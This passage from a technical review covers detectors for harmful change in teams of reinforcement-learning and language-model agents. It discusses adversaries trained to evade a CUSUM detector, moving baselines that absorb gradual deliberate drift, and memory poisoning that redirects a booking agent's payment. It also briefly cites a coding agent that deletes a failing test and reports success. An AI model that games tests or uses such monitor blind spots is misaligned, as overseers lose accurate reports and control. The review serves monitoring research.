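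The operator can't take the threshold from a table for Gaussian readings, because the scores are skewed. With d = 4, a normal agent's score falls more than three standard deviations below its mean in 1.4% of steps, about ten times as often as a Gaussian reading would.

### Results on four teams

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four environments from PettingZoo, a public collection of multi-agent tasks. In each environment, an adversary controlled one agent's actions.

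| Environment | Task | Agents | Action components | Steps per episode | Team reward, normal | Team reward, worst interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Two-legged robots carry a package | 5 | 4 | 200 | −12.7 | −107.6 |
| Tag | Three predators chase one prey | 4 | 5 | 25 | 101.8 | 64.9 |
| World Comm | Four agents, one of them a leader, chase a fifth | 5 | 9 | 25 | 37.6 | 26.7 |
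| Pistonball | Pistons push a ball to the left | 10 | 1 | 125 | 228.6 | 83.1 |

The table gives the reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each kind of interference. The AUC is roughly the probability that the detector gives a disturbed episode a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure in brackets is how much the interference reduced the team's reward, as a share of the reduction from the most damaging interference in that environment.

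| Interference | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to lower the reward as far as possible | 0.996 (100%) | 0.993 (100%) | 0.995 (100%) | 0.999 (100%) |
| Trained also to avoid detection | 0.929 (89%) | 0.988 (99%) | 0.992 (90%) | 0.907 (91%) |
| The same, with more weight on avoiding detection | 0.954 (81%) | 0.968 (88%) | 0.912 (69%) | 0.876 (61%) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (66%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.997 (18%) |
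| Small shifts to the normal actions | 0.674 (32%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.581 (9%) |

The detector finds the worst interference almost perfectly in every environment, and an adversary that tries to hide from it gains little. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only interference with very limited impact can escape detection. Their results in two of the environments fit this conclusion less well. In Tag, random actions do 91% of the maximum damage, yet the AUC is only 0.843. In World Comm, random actions lower the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, a loss the researchers call negligible, and the AUC is 0.677. Random actions are hard to detect when the teammate's normal actions are hard to predict, because the predicted distribution is then so wide that almost any action fits it.

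The worst interference triggered an alarm in fewer than five steps on average, and immediately in Multiwalker, with very few false alarms. These averages exclude episodes where the detector missed the interference. In Tag, five steps is a fifth of an episode.

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal episodes with at least one alarm, not an ARL. A 1% rate would mean one false alarm about every 2,500 steps in Tag and about every 20,000 in Multiwalker. The test used 500 episodes per condition, too few to measure a rate much below 0.2%. An operator who runs thousands of episodes a day would need a test with more episodes to know how many false alarms to expect.

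Modelling the components of an action together was essential. When Kazari and colleagues treated the components as independent, the AUC for random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. CUSUM helped less consistently. Replacing it with an average over a window lowered the AUC for random actions in Multiwalker from 0.995 to 0.68. The change hardly affected the results for the worst interference, which causes a shift large enough to detect without accumulating much evidence, and it raised some of the results for the adversary that tried to hide.

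Detection also depends on what each agent monitors. When agents looked for anything unusual in their own observations instead of in their teammates' actions, the AUC for the worst interference was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag.

### The 2023 version for discrete actions

The detector is based on an earlier one from Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which handles agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. In the earlier detector, the network predicts a probability for each action, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen action's probability to the highest probability.

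The mean of this score depends on the situation. If five actions are equally likely, every choice scores zero. If one has probability 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the mean is 0.2 × log(0.05/0.8), or −0.55. Without a constant mean, the researchers didn't use CUSUM. They averaged the scores over a window or over the whole episode, and raised an alarm when the average fell below a threshold. (A monitor could also compute the expected mean from each prediction and subtract it, which would make CUSUM usable for discrete actions too.)

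The AUC for the most damaging interference was between 0.979 and 1 in four environments. In a StarCraft battle of up to 150 steps, the average delay was under 10 steps when the interference began at the start of the episode and around 20 or less when it began at a random time. These delays include missed episodes, each counted up to its end, so they are more informative than the later ones.

In a food-gathering task, however, Kazari and colleagues trained an adversary that did as much damage as the most damaging one, yet the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. They suggest that the agents may see too little of the same surroundings to predict one another, or that the task may require such exact cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy ruins it.

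The discrete version also scales badly to continuous actions. Dividing each component into three levels gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible actions in Tag and 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 in World Comm. The Gaussian version needs 20 outputs in Tag and 54 in World Comm.

### How far the assumptions hold

CUSUM's optimality proof assumes independent observations, and Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores aren't independent. If the watching agent knew everything that affects its teammate's next action, its prediction errors would be independent, and so would the scores. But a teammate may react for several steps to something the watcher can't see, so surprising scores can come in runs. This makes false alarms more frequent than the theory predicts. The published false-alarm rates include this effect because the researchers measured them by counting alarms in normal episodes, rather than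 calculating them from the theory.

The Gaussian assumption was checked by comparing the average score of normal agents with −d/2. The two were close, at −2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker and −4.441 against −4.5 in World Comm. This is a weak test, because the average score is −d/2 for a distribution of any shape, provided the network predicts the right mean and covariance. The shape of the distribution affects the score's variance and extreme values, which determine the false-alarm rate.

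The assumption fails, for example, with a corridor robot when the detector has no record of who arrived first. If west is coded as −1 and east as +1, the best Gaussian prediction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both directions then always score −½, which is the expected score, so the detector can't detect that the robot has lost its cue. A robot that drove down the middle would get the best score.

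Finding the responsible agent is a separate problem. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, disturbed one agent and recorded which agent's policy first became unstable. The disturbed agent was first in 84% to 99% of episodes, depending on the task and the training algorithm. In the other episodes, a small deviation destabilized a more sensitive teammate first. Tracing the influence of each agent's actions backwards in time raised the accuracy to between 88% and 99%. Kazari and colleagues count an episode as detected when any healthy agent raises an alarm, and they don't report how often the alarms identify the wrong teammate.

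An operator who has the agents' policies does not need a predictor. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) compare the probability of each observed action under the prescribed policy with its probability under possible deviations. In a simulated predator-prey game, one predator was supposed to move at random but followed a chasing rule in a fraction ε of its moves. The detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², so an agent that deviates half as often takes about four times as long to detect. CUSUM likewise takes about four times as long to detect a Gaussian shift of half the size.

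### Rewards as a signal

A monitor can track any reinforcement learner's rewards without a predictor or access to the policies. But the rewards within an episode violate nearly every assumption of a standard control chart. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent controlling a simulated running robot. The agent's rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps, and their variance changed throughout the 1,000-step episode.

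The method treats each episode as a single vector, just as a multivariate chart treats the measurements of a whole group at one step. Successive episodes of a fixed agent are independent even if the steps within them aren't. The method estimates the mean and covariance of the rewards at all steps from a set of reference episodes, then gives more weight to the steps that carry more information.

Suppose the rewards from the two halves of an episode are independent, with variance 1 in the first half and 9 in the second, and a fault lowers both by the same amount. If the test simply adds the two rewards, most of the noise comes from the second half. Weighting each half by the inverse of its variance multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio by 2.8, so the test needs about a third as many episodes to detect the fault.

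To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, compute the test statistic for each simulated history, and set the threshold from the results. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. Their test detected deteriorating rewards faster and more often than three alternatives, in some cases by orders of magnitude. With the running robot, 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results. They tested single agents, but the method would work the same way on the shared reward of a team with fixed policies.

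Even a good test can find only what affects the reward. Shefin and colleagues compared pairs of identical disturbances to the same agent, one made when their analysis found a teammate highly sensitive to that agent's actions and one made when it didn't. The teammate stayed unstable for longer after the disturbance at the sensitive moment in 54% to 82% of pairs, but the reward dropped more in only 48% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. This could mean that instability doesn't always show up in the reward, or that much of the instability did no harm.

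### Separating the learner from its task

While an agent is still learning, its rewards change even if nothing else does. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) presents a way to remove this effect for a single learner. At each training iteration the learner plays 100 episodes, and the detector compares them with the 100 episodes from ten iterations earlier. The learner played the two sets with different policies, so their returns aren't directly comparable.

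The detector therefore picks a third policy close to both. It weights each episode by how much more or less probable its actions would have been under that policy, a technique called importance sampling. This produces two estimates of what the third policy would earn. If the task hasn't changed, the estimates agree on average, even if the learner's policy has changed.

A significance test at the 5% level then compares the estimates. A running sum goes up by one if they differ significantly and down by one otherwise, but never below zero. An alarm is raised when the sum reaches three. If the tests are independent, this simple CUSUM has an ARL of about 8,000 tests.

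Canonaco and colleagues tested the detector on two standard control problems, swinging up a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley, with 50 runs for each setting. They corrupted the learner's velocity reading by a gradually increasing amount. The detector found every change, with average delays of 3.7 to 4.8 iterations, and raised no false alarm in the 50 iterations before the change. Each iteration is 100 episodes, so the average delays were roughly 370 to 480 episodes.

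The experimental conditions were favourable to detection. The researchers switched the detector on only after learning had converged, and cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.00001 so that the policies stayed close together. The detector alternates between collecting reference data for ten iterations and testing for ten, and in every experiment the change came exactly as a testing phase began. If an abrupt change came at the start of a collecting phase, the reference data and the test data would both come from after the change, and the detector would miss it.

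Extending the method to a team would be difficult. An episode's weight would be the product of all the agents' weights, which becomes very noisy as the team grows. The extended method would also require access to every agent's policy.

Later methods for single learners had other limitations. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) reports quite high false-alarm rates in a test of CUSUM on anomaly scores. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* presents a test that needs no model of the environment but works on stored data rather than a live stream.

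### A team in training

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran a detector while training a team of two agents, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message. The listener sees the landmarks and the message, and moves. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how close the listener gets to the goal, so they have to develop a common code. Training lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each.

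At episode 20,000 the researchers changed the task in one of two ways. In one scenario, the rewarded target became the landmark farthest from the original goal. In the other, the landmarks changed colour from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, so the old code might no longer work. They ran each scenario three times with different random seeds.

Their detector works on the return R<sub>e</sub> of each episode e, in three steps:

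1. **Moving average.** Average the last eight returns to get R̄<sub>e</sub>.
2. **Moving variance.** Compute V<sub>e</sub> = β(R̄<sub>e</sub> − R̄<sub>e−1</sub>)² + (1 − β)V<sub>e−1</sub>, with β = 2/3. This is large when the average is changing quickly.
3. **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.** Compare the latest ten values of V with a sample of earlier ones from a window of 25. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, and the alarm sounds when D exceeds √(−log α / 10), with α = 0.0002.

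The threshold works out to 0.92. With ten values in each sample, D is always a multiple of 0.1, so it exceeds the threshold only when it equals 1. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if all ten recent values are higher than every value in the earlier sample, or all are lower.

To find out what each step contributes, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also ran the test on the moving average alone and on the raw returns. The table gives means over three runs and the standard deviation of the delay.

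| Scenario and detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change, full pipeline | 251 ± 196 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward change, no variance step | 104 ± 77 | 298 | 286 |
| Reward change, raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Colour change, full pipeline | 262 ± 57 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Colour change, no variance step | 52 ± 49 | 300 | 296 |
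| Colour change, raw returns | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

The full pipeline's delay of 251 episodes is about 6,300 environment steps. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe the results as a trade-off, in which the version without the variance step detects changes sooner but raises too many alarms, though the results can also be read less favourably.

### Could the delays be chance?

Without the variance step, the detector raised 298 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the reward change, or one every 67 episodes. If it had kept raising alarms at random at this rate, unaffected by the change, the first alarm after the change would have come about 67 episodes later on average. The measured delays were 104 and 52 episodes, well within the variation expected from three runs. The number of alarms was also about the same before and after the change, so there is no evidence that this version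 detected the change.

The excess alarms come from the smoothing. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) introduced this form of the test and derived its guarantee for independent observations. Two samples of ten independent values from the same distribution have a 2 in 184,756 chance of not overlapping at all. A detector that tests after every episode should therefore raise about 0.2 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, and the test on raw returns raised almost none.

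Successive moving averages, however, share seven of their eight returns, which gives them a correlation of 0.875 even if the returns are independent. Ten averages in a row use only 17 returns, so they tend to drift up or down together. The recent ones often lie entirely above or below the earlier ones by chance, so the test raises more than a thousand times as many alarms as its theory predicts.

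The variance step removes most of this overlap, because the difference between two successive averages, (R<sub>e</sub> − R<sub>e−8</sub>)/8, depends on only two returns. Some memory remains because a third of each value of V carries over to the next. The full pipeline therefore raised about 10 alarms before the change, far fewer than 298 but still about 50 times the theoretical number. When the researchers set β to 0.5, so that half of each value carried over, the number rose to 44. With β = 1, nothing carried over, and the detector raised no alarms before or after the change.

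Chance alone would rarely produce delays as short as the full pipeline's. In the reward scenario, the pipeline raised about one alarm every 1,900 episodes before the change, and its first alarm after the change came after an average of 251 episodes over three runs. If alarms came at random at the earlier rate, the average delay would be this short less than 1% of the time. The figure for the colour scenario is also less than 1%.

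The evidence from the colour scenario is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared settings on the same three runs that they report. With a moving average over five episodes instead of eight, the average delay was 674 episodes, and by the same calculation random alarms would do as well 37% of the time. With a moving average over ten episodes, the average delay was 1,100 episodes, and random alarms would do as well 16% of the time. The reward scenario is the better test because it used different seeds, but it has only three runs, and their delays vary widely.

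It is also unclear what triggered the pipeline's alarm. A sudden drop in the returns shifts the difference R<sub>e</sub> − R<sub>e−8</sub> for only eight episodes, after which both returns come from the new regime. An alarm 250 episodes later must have another cause, such as returns that vary more while the agents work out a new code.

In Raab and colleagues' work, false alarms did little harm because each one only made a classifier retrain on recent data. They matter more when a person has to investigate them. In the reward scenario, the full pipeline raised about 23 alarms per run, and an operator could not have told from the alarms alone which one marked the change.

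## Can a monitor tell learning from an unwanted change?

While agents are learning, as the speaker and the listener were, their measurements drift even if nothing is wrong. Suppose learning raises a measurement by 0.01 standard deviations per step. On a chart with fixed three-sigma limits, the mean reaches the upper limit after 300 steps, after which more than half of all readings trigger an alarm. Because noise adds to the drift, the first false alarm usually comes much sooner, half of the time within about 90 steps, compared with 256 for a stable stream. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline and the common setting (k = 0.5, h = 5) does no better. Its sum starts to climb steadily once the mean passes 0.5, at step 50, and reaches the threshold about 30 steps later.

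The obvious remedy is a moving baseline, re-estimated at every step from the latest 200 readings, for example. The readings in that window are about 100 steps old on average, so the baseline lags behind the current level by about one standard deviation. The limits also widen a little because the window mixes readings from different levels. While the learning continues, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 130 steps. That is more often than without drift, but much less often than with a fixed baseline, which eventually produces an alarm at almost every step.

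A moving baseline also adapts to faults. The table shows how a chart with a 200-step window behaves after a fault suddenly raises the mean by four standard deviations while the agents are not learning.

| Steps since the fault | Share of the window that is new | Mean reading minus baseline | Upper limit minus baseline | Chance of an alarm at the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 84% |
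| 10 | 5% | 3.8 | 4.0 | 43% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.6 | 4.7 | 14% |
| 50 | 25% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 2.0 | 6.7 | almost 0 |
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3% |

The chart raises about ten alarms, nearly all in the first 30 steps, although the fault persists. The baseline has hardly moved by step 50, but the window now contains readings from two different levels, and the wider spread stops the alarms. Shortening the window to 50 steps reduces the lag behind the learning to a quarter of a standard deviation, but makes the alarms fade four times as fast.

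### From answers to a chart

To chart a group of language-model agents, the monitor has to turn text into numbers. The method in Bridgeford and Helm's *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* takes five steps:

1. Put the same questions to every agent on each date, several times over, because a language model may answer differently each time.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. Average the vectors of the repeated answers to each question.
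3. Stack an agent's averages for one date into a table with one row per question. The distance between two such tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.
4. Compute this distance for every pair of tables. With N agents and T dates, the result is a matrix with NT rows and NT columns.
5. Apply multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from the matrix. Each agent on each date becomes a point in a space of few dimensions, placed so that the distances between points match the matrix as closely as possible.

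For example, three tables at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another become points at the corners of a right-angled triangle. If an agent's answers change between two dates, its point moves.

The point also moves a little by chance, because repeated answers vary. A permutation test measures how much movement chance can produce. If the agent hasn't changed, the dates of its answers are interchangeable. The test therefore shuffles the repeated answers between the two dates at random, places the two new points on the original map and measures the distance between them. It does this many times. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 0.021.

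For a whole group, the test compares two sets of points, one from each date. Its statistic is twice the mean distance between agents on different dates, minus the mean distance between agents on the first date, minus the mean distance between agents on the second. Each shuffle picks about half the agents at random and swaps each one's two dates.

Bridgeford and Helm set the agent-level test to a false-positive rate of 5%, but in simulations the actual rate was 5% to 10%. Shuffling one agent's answers changes its distances to all the others, which disturbs the map the test relies on. They also tried a version that draws the map from half of the repeated answers and runs the test on the other half. The table compares both versions on 25 simulated agents and a medium-sized change.

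| Repeats per question | Changes detected, ordinary test | False positives, ordinary test | Changes detected, split test | False positives, split test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 7–10% | 68% | 4–5% |
| 20 | 91% | 7% | 78% | 5% |
| 50 | 97% | 7% | 94% | 5–6% |

Splitting the answers fixes the false positives, and with 50 repeats it reduces statistical power only slightly. But every repeat requires another call to the language model.

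### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

The main test of the method used agents that imitated 99 members of the US Congress. Each agent combined the same small language model with one politician's tweets. The test covered 14 dates, the ends of the first and third quarters of each year from 2018 to 2024. It used three sets of 100 questions, on public health, on general politics, and on chocolate and other sweets. For each date, every agent answered each question 25 times with the help of the two most relevant tweets posted up to that date, for a total of about 10.4 million answers.

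If the method works, the answers about health should have shifted most around the COVID-19 pandemic, and the answers about sweets should have shown no such pattern. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved on average, then compared this with a ranking by closeness to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. The results below are values of Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

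| Questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The four intervals with the clearest shifts on the health questions were the four in those two years. With 13 intervals, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.21 by chance alone, so the gap of 0.17 between health and politics could easily be luck. The contrast with sweets is better evidence that the method picked up the pandemic rather than a general change in how politicians tweet. The choice of embedding model hardly mattered, since the sizes of the group-level shifts on the health questions correlated at more than 0.99 across four models.

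The study is a limited test of monitoring. The agents never talked to one another, although the politicians behind the tweets did. The analysis looked back over all seven years at once, so it doesn't measure detection delay. The language model also stayed the same throughout, so only the tweets could change the answers. An operator whose agents also receive new tools and models would find a shift harder to explain.

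False positives also add up. Testing 99 agents over 13 intervals takes 1,287 tests per question set. At a false positive rate of 5% to 10%, 64 to 129 of them would flag an agent that hadn't changed.

Generating the answers took about 126 hours on one H100 data-centre processor. The agent-level test also takes a lot of computation, because every shuffle requires new distances from the shuffled agent to all the others on all dates. Testing all 99 agents over one interval with 1,000 shuffles takes roughly 10 trillion basic operations by the paper's complexity formula. The group-level test reuses the same distances in every shuffle and needs about 10 million operations once it has them, so an operator can run it routinely and save the agent-level test for the intervals the group test flags.

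### Five agents that have to keep learning

Helm and colleagues built a control chart on this method and tried it on agents that do interact. The first round of scaling gives a cloud of points for each date, with one point per agent. They add a second round, which measures the distances between the clouds and uses them to place the dates along a line. Each date then has a single number, which they plot on a Shewhart chart.

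Each of the five agents had a memory. There were 50 questions, and the answers to ten of them changed at random, each with a probability of 4% per step. At the start, every agent knew a fifth of the answers. When an answer later changed, only the agent that originally had that question received the new answer, and the others could learn it only by asking. At each step, every agent picked another agent and asked it five questions.

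The first experiment showed that the group needs to keep learning. Agents that kept the first answer they stored soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the ten changing questions, the same as guessing. Agents that gave more weight to recent memories stayed far more accurate.

The second experiment compared two kinds of limits on the learning group. Fixed limits, estimated from steps 100 to 300, produced repeated false alarms. Every agent was doing its job, but the charted number drifted steadily below its old mean and repeatedly fell below the lower limit. Limits estimated from a moving window of 200 steps produced few alarms.

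Helm and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to estimate how often alarms occur, which would have been too expensive with a real language model. They replaced it with a short program that returns the stored answer if there is one and otherwise replies "I don't know". In 100 repetitions, a rapid change in one agent's behaviour produced a clear burst of alarms on the moving chart. The program had nearly the same accuracy as the language model in a direct comparison, but these very simple agents only look things up and pass them on, without planning or using tools.

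### What a moving baseline can't detect

The fading alarms in the table at the start of this section illustrate a general result. Helm and colleagues prove that if a stream's mean jumps and stays at its new level, a chart with a moving window of w steps has a higher chance of an alarm than normal only during the first w steps after the jump. After that, the alarm probability equals the ordinary false-alarm rate.

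The proof needs one observation. The chart compares the latest reading with the window through the ratio

(X<sub>n</sub> − mean of the window) / (standard deviation of the window).

Adding the same constant to the reading and to everything in the window leaves this ratio unchanged, so once the window contains only data from after the jump, the chart behaves exactly as it did before. Multiplying everything by a constant doesn't change the ratio either, so a lasting change in the spread of the readings also stops affecting the chart. Only a change in the shape of the distribution could keep affecting it.

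A CUSUM on a moving baseline can accumulate evidence of a change only until the baseline window fills with data from after the change. With a 200-step window, it still catches a jump of one standard deviation in about 11 steps, almost as fast as with a fixed baseline. If it misses the change before the window fills, its later increments have the same distribution as if nothing had changed. A CUSUM on a fixed baseline keeps accumulating evidence of the change, but it also accumulates shifts caused by learning.

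With further assumptions about how agents influence one another, Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline can also absorb deliberate change if the change is gradual enough. They combine these results into a trade-off between adaptivity and security. A monitor is adaptive if false alarms don't become more frequent when agents respond to real changes in their environment, and secure if it detects harmful drift. Moving limits make a monitor adaptive but not secure, and fixed limits do the opposite.

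The paper proves only part of this statement, namely that moving limits can fail on security and that fixed limits fail on adaptivity. For the second point, it argues that a legitimate shift larger than the limit triggers an alarm with a probability close to one. That is too strong for a single reading, since about 69% of readings cross a limit of 3 standard deviations when the mean moves by 3.5. The conclusion still holds, because at that rate an alarm comes within a few steps. But the paper doesn't prove that fixed limits detect every harmful drift, and they would take a long time to detect a small drift that stops well inside them.

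The broadest claim, that no monitor of any kind can achieve both aims against every adversary, is a conjecture. It is plausible for a monitor that receives only the charted number, since no detector can distinguish two causes that change that number in the same way. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist for monitors with more information, such as logs of tool calls or of what agents write to memory, but they have not shown it.

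The theory falls short of a working monitor in two more ways. The method fits its map to all dates at once, so the position of step 300 depends partly on answers from step 800. An online version would have to fix the map in advance and place each new date on it, and nobody knows yet how much less accurate that would be. The theory also assumes that in-control readings are independent and that their distribution never changes. The simulated group violates both conditions, and a group that met the second would not need a moving baseline. The lemma is best read as a limit on what such a chart can do under ideal conditions. With real drift, false alarms will be more frequent than the theory predicts.

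### Questions whose answers should not change

The trade-off is less severe if the operator can find a measurement that learning does not affect. In the simulation, the answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed, but the chart combined those questions with the other ten.

Charting the 40 separately would allow fixed limits. Suppose the five agents normally get 2% of these answers wrong. That is 4 wrong answers out of 200 per round, with a standard deviation of about 2, so a three-sigma chart alarms at 10 or more. If one agent starts getting a quarter of these questions wrong, the average rises to about 13, and the chart has an almost 90% chance of alarming in the first round. Changes in the answers to the other ten questions don't affect this chart.

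Separate charts for each topic matter because a change on one topic is easily lost among the others. Bridgeford and Helm ran simulations with 20 questions, shifting each affected question by the same amount. Their ordinary test detected the change 93% of the time when all 20 questions shifted, 58% when about half did, and 8% when only one did, which was no better than the false-positive rate.

With questions of opinion, it is harder to be sure that an answer should not change. The simulated politicians' answers about sweets changed too, presumably because the agents drew on new tweets whatever the topic. The operator can use such questions to measure the background drift and subtract it. If a new writing style moves the answers about health and about sweets by the same amount, the difference between the two stays constant. Subtracting adds noise, since the difference between two equally noisy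 and independent measurements has 1.4 times the noise of one. It also fails if learning affects the two topics differently.

### A second chart with a fixed baseline

Statisticians who monitor prediction models face the same absorption problem. Some of their detectors rank each new score among all earlier ones and look for ranks that are consistently too high or too low. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe how scores from after a change enter the pool and make later ones look ordinary. Suppose a pool holds 100 normal scores and a fault pushes every later score above all of them. The first faulty score ranks at the top, but once 100 faulty scores have joined the pool, the next one can rank anywhere in the upper half. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that this most affects the detection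 of early changes, because the pool is still small and the new scores soon make up much of it.

Both papers keep the reference data fixed. Liu and colleagues found that after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their version detected a shift two to five times faster than earlier methods. But a fixed reference also makes learning look like a shift, so it can't replace the moving baseline in a group that learns.

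An operator can run both a moving chart, which reacts to sudden changes, and a fixed chart, which measures how far the group's behaviour has moved since a person last approved it. The fixed chart needs wide limits. With learning at 0.01 standard deviations per step, a limit of six standard deviations typically produces its first alarm around step 390, compared with step 90 for a limit of three. When the alarm sounds, someone should review the group and, if all is well, set a new baseline. This doesn't separate good drift from bad, but it prevents either from continuing indefinitely without a review, and the protection it gives depends on the quality of that review.

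### Logs of known updates

Operators can trace some changes to a specific date and source. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends that they log the approval of every change to an agent's standing instructions or text-generation settings, and track which model version the supplier is running. If an alarm comes just after an approved update, that update is a likely explanation.

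An alarm that soon follows an update is stronger evidence that the update caused the change when updates are rare. If the operator makes one update a week and attributes any alarm in the following 24 hours to it, an unrelated alarm has a one in seven chance of being wrongly attributed to the update. With daily updates, every alarm would be attributed to an update. Even when an update probably did cause the change, the operator still has to find out whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

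Logs help least with the kind of learning that Helm and colleagues simulated, in which agents store something new at nearly every step, because the log contains the entry that caused a change but doesn't show which one it was. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. To find out which memory changed the behaviour, they replay the task with one memory neutralised at a time. This takes one replay per memory for every action, which is too slow for live monitoring, so they run the replays in advance and train a model to predict the results.

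### Detecting a change in the rate of change

If drift is normal, the operator can chart its speed. In *Euclidean mirrors and first-order changepoints in network time series*, Chen, Lubberts and colleagues (2024) study networks whose connections constantly evolve. They define a first-order change point as a moment when the rate of evolution changes. To find it, they reduce each network to a position on a line, much as Helm and colleagues later did with groups of agents. They then fit two straight segments to the positions over time and take the bend where the segments meet as the change point. In networks of laboratory-grown brain tissue, they placed it at day 188, when inhibitory neurons were developing. *Vertex misalignment and changepoint localization in network time series* (2026) shows for one model that the bend remains even when the identities of the network's members are shuffled.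 That could help an operator who can't match agents from one date to the next.

Steady learning would cause no alarm on such a chart, but slopes are hard to measure. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a slope fitted to n readings has a standard error of √(12/n³). To detect a rise in drift from 0.01 to 0.02 per step at three standard errors, the operator needs about 130 readings on each side of the change. By then the extra drift has moved the measurement by 1.3 standard deviations.

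Timing is a further obstacle because a live monitor looks for changes near the end of the record. In Chen and colleagues' error bound, one factor is ten times larger for a change point 5% from the end than for one in the middle. Their test for whether there is a bend compares the difference in slopes with simulations of a network that has none, so an operator would first need a realistic simulation of normal learning. Learning also changes speed by itself. It is often fast at first and slow later, and it speeds up again when the task changes.

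### Measuring harm instead of change

All the charts so far detect change, but someone must then judge whether it is bad. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a detector designed to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. The operator chooses a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance. The detector computes a range of plausible values for the original loss and another for the current loss. It raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible current value exceeds the highest plausible original value by more than the tolerance. Changes in the agents' behavior therefore shouldn't trigger an alarm unless their work gets worse. The method's limit on false alarms holds even while the data drift.

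When the data drift, though, the detector tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which responds slowly. Suppose the original error rate is 5%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the error rate jumps to 25% after 1,000 normal tasks. The average passes 10% only after another 334 tasks, and the alarm comes even later. Starting a fresh test at every step, which the paper describes as a way to detect change points, avoids this delay, but it requires more computation and gives a weaker guarantee.

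*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes a step further towards identifying the cause. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients. One test monitors only the patients' characteristics, and another monitors the model's errors. If somewhat younger patients begin to arrive, the first test detects the change, and the second gives more weight to past cases that resemble them, so it raises no alarm. If a new microbe makes the disease worse in children, errors rise although the patients' characteristics stay the same. An alarm from the second test alone therefore points to a change in the disease. A similar monitor for agents would distinguish a new mix of tasks from worse work on the same tasks, but nobody appears to have tried the method on a group of agents.

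Both methods work only if the operator knows the correct outcome of at least some tasks and the agents can't tamper with it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes cases in which learning is the unwanted change, because agents improve their success rate by weakening the rules they work under. In one example, a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports success. A chart of passed tests would show this as an improvement, so the operator has to keep a copy of the tests where the agents can't change it.

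## How well do the detectors work on language-model agents at work?

A CUSUM on an agent's logs can catch a sudden change in the agent's behavior, such as getting stuck in a loop, if the run continues long enough afterwards. It misses most failures that end within a few steps, and the operator has to recalibrate it whenever the model changes. In a small test on naturally occurring failures, it did no better than guessing.

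### One sum for each kind of measurement

Much of the evidence comes from Dubey, whose basic monitor receives 43 numbers at every step of an agent's run: 32 describe the text produced at that step, 4 describe the model's uncertainty about its words, and 7 describe the action, including how long it took and whether it caused an error.

The monitor handles these three groups separately. For each group, a recurrent network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. The network's internal connections are random and stay fixed. Only its output layer learns, from healthy runs alone, which takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a fully trained network of a standard type. At each step, the monitor then does the following:

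1. Divide every prediction error by its typical size in healthy runs, and square the result.
2. Take the largest squared error in each group, averaged over several random networks.
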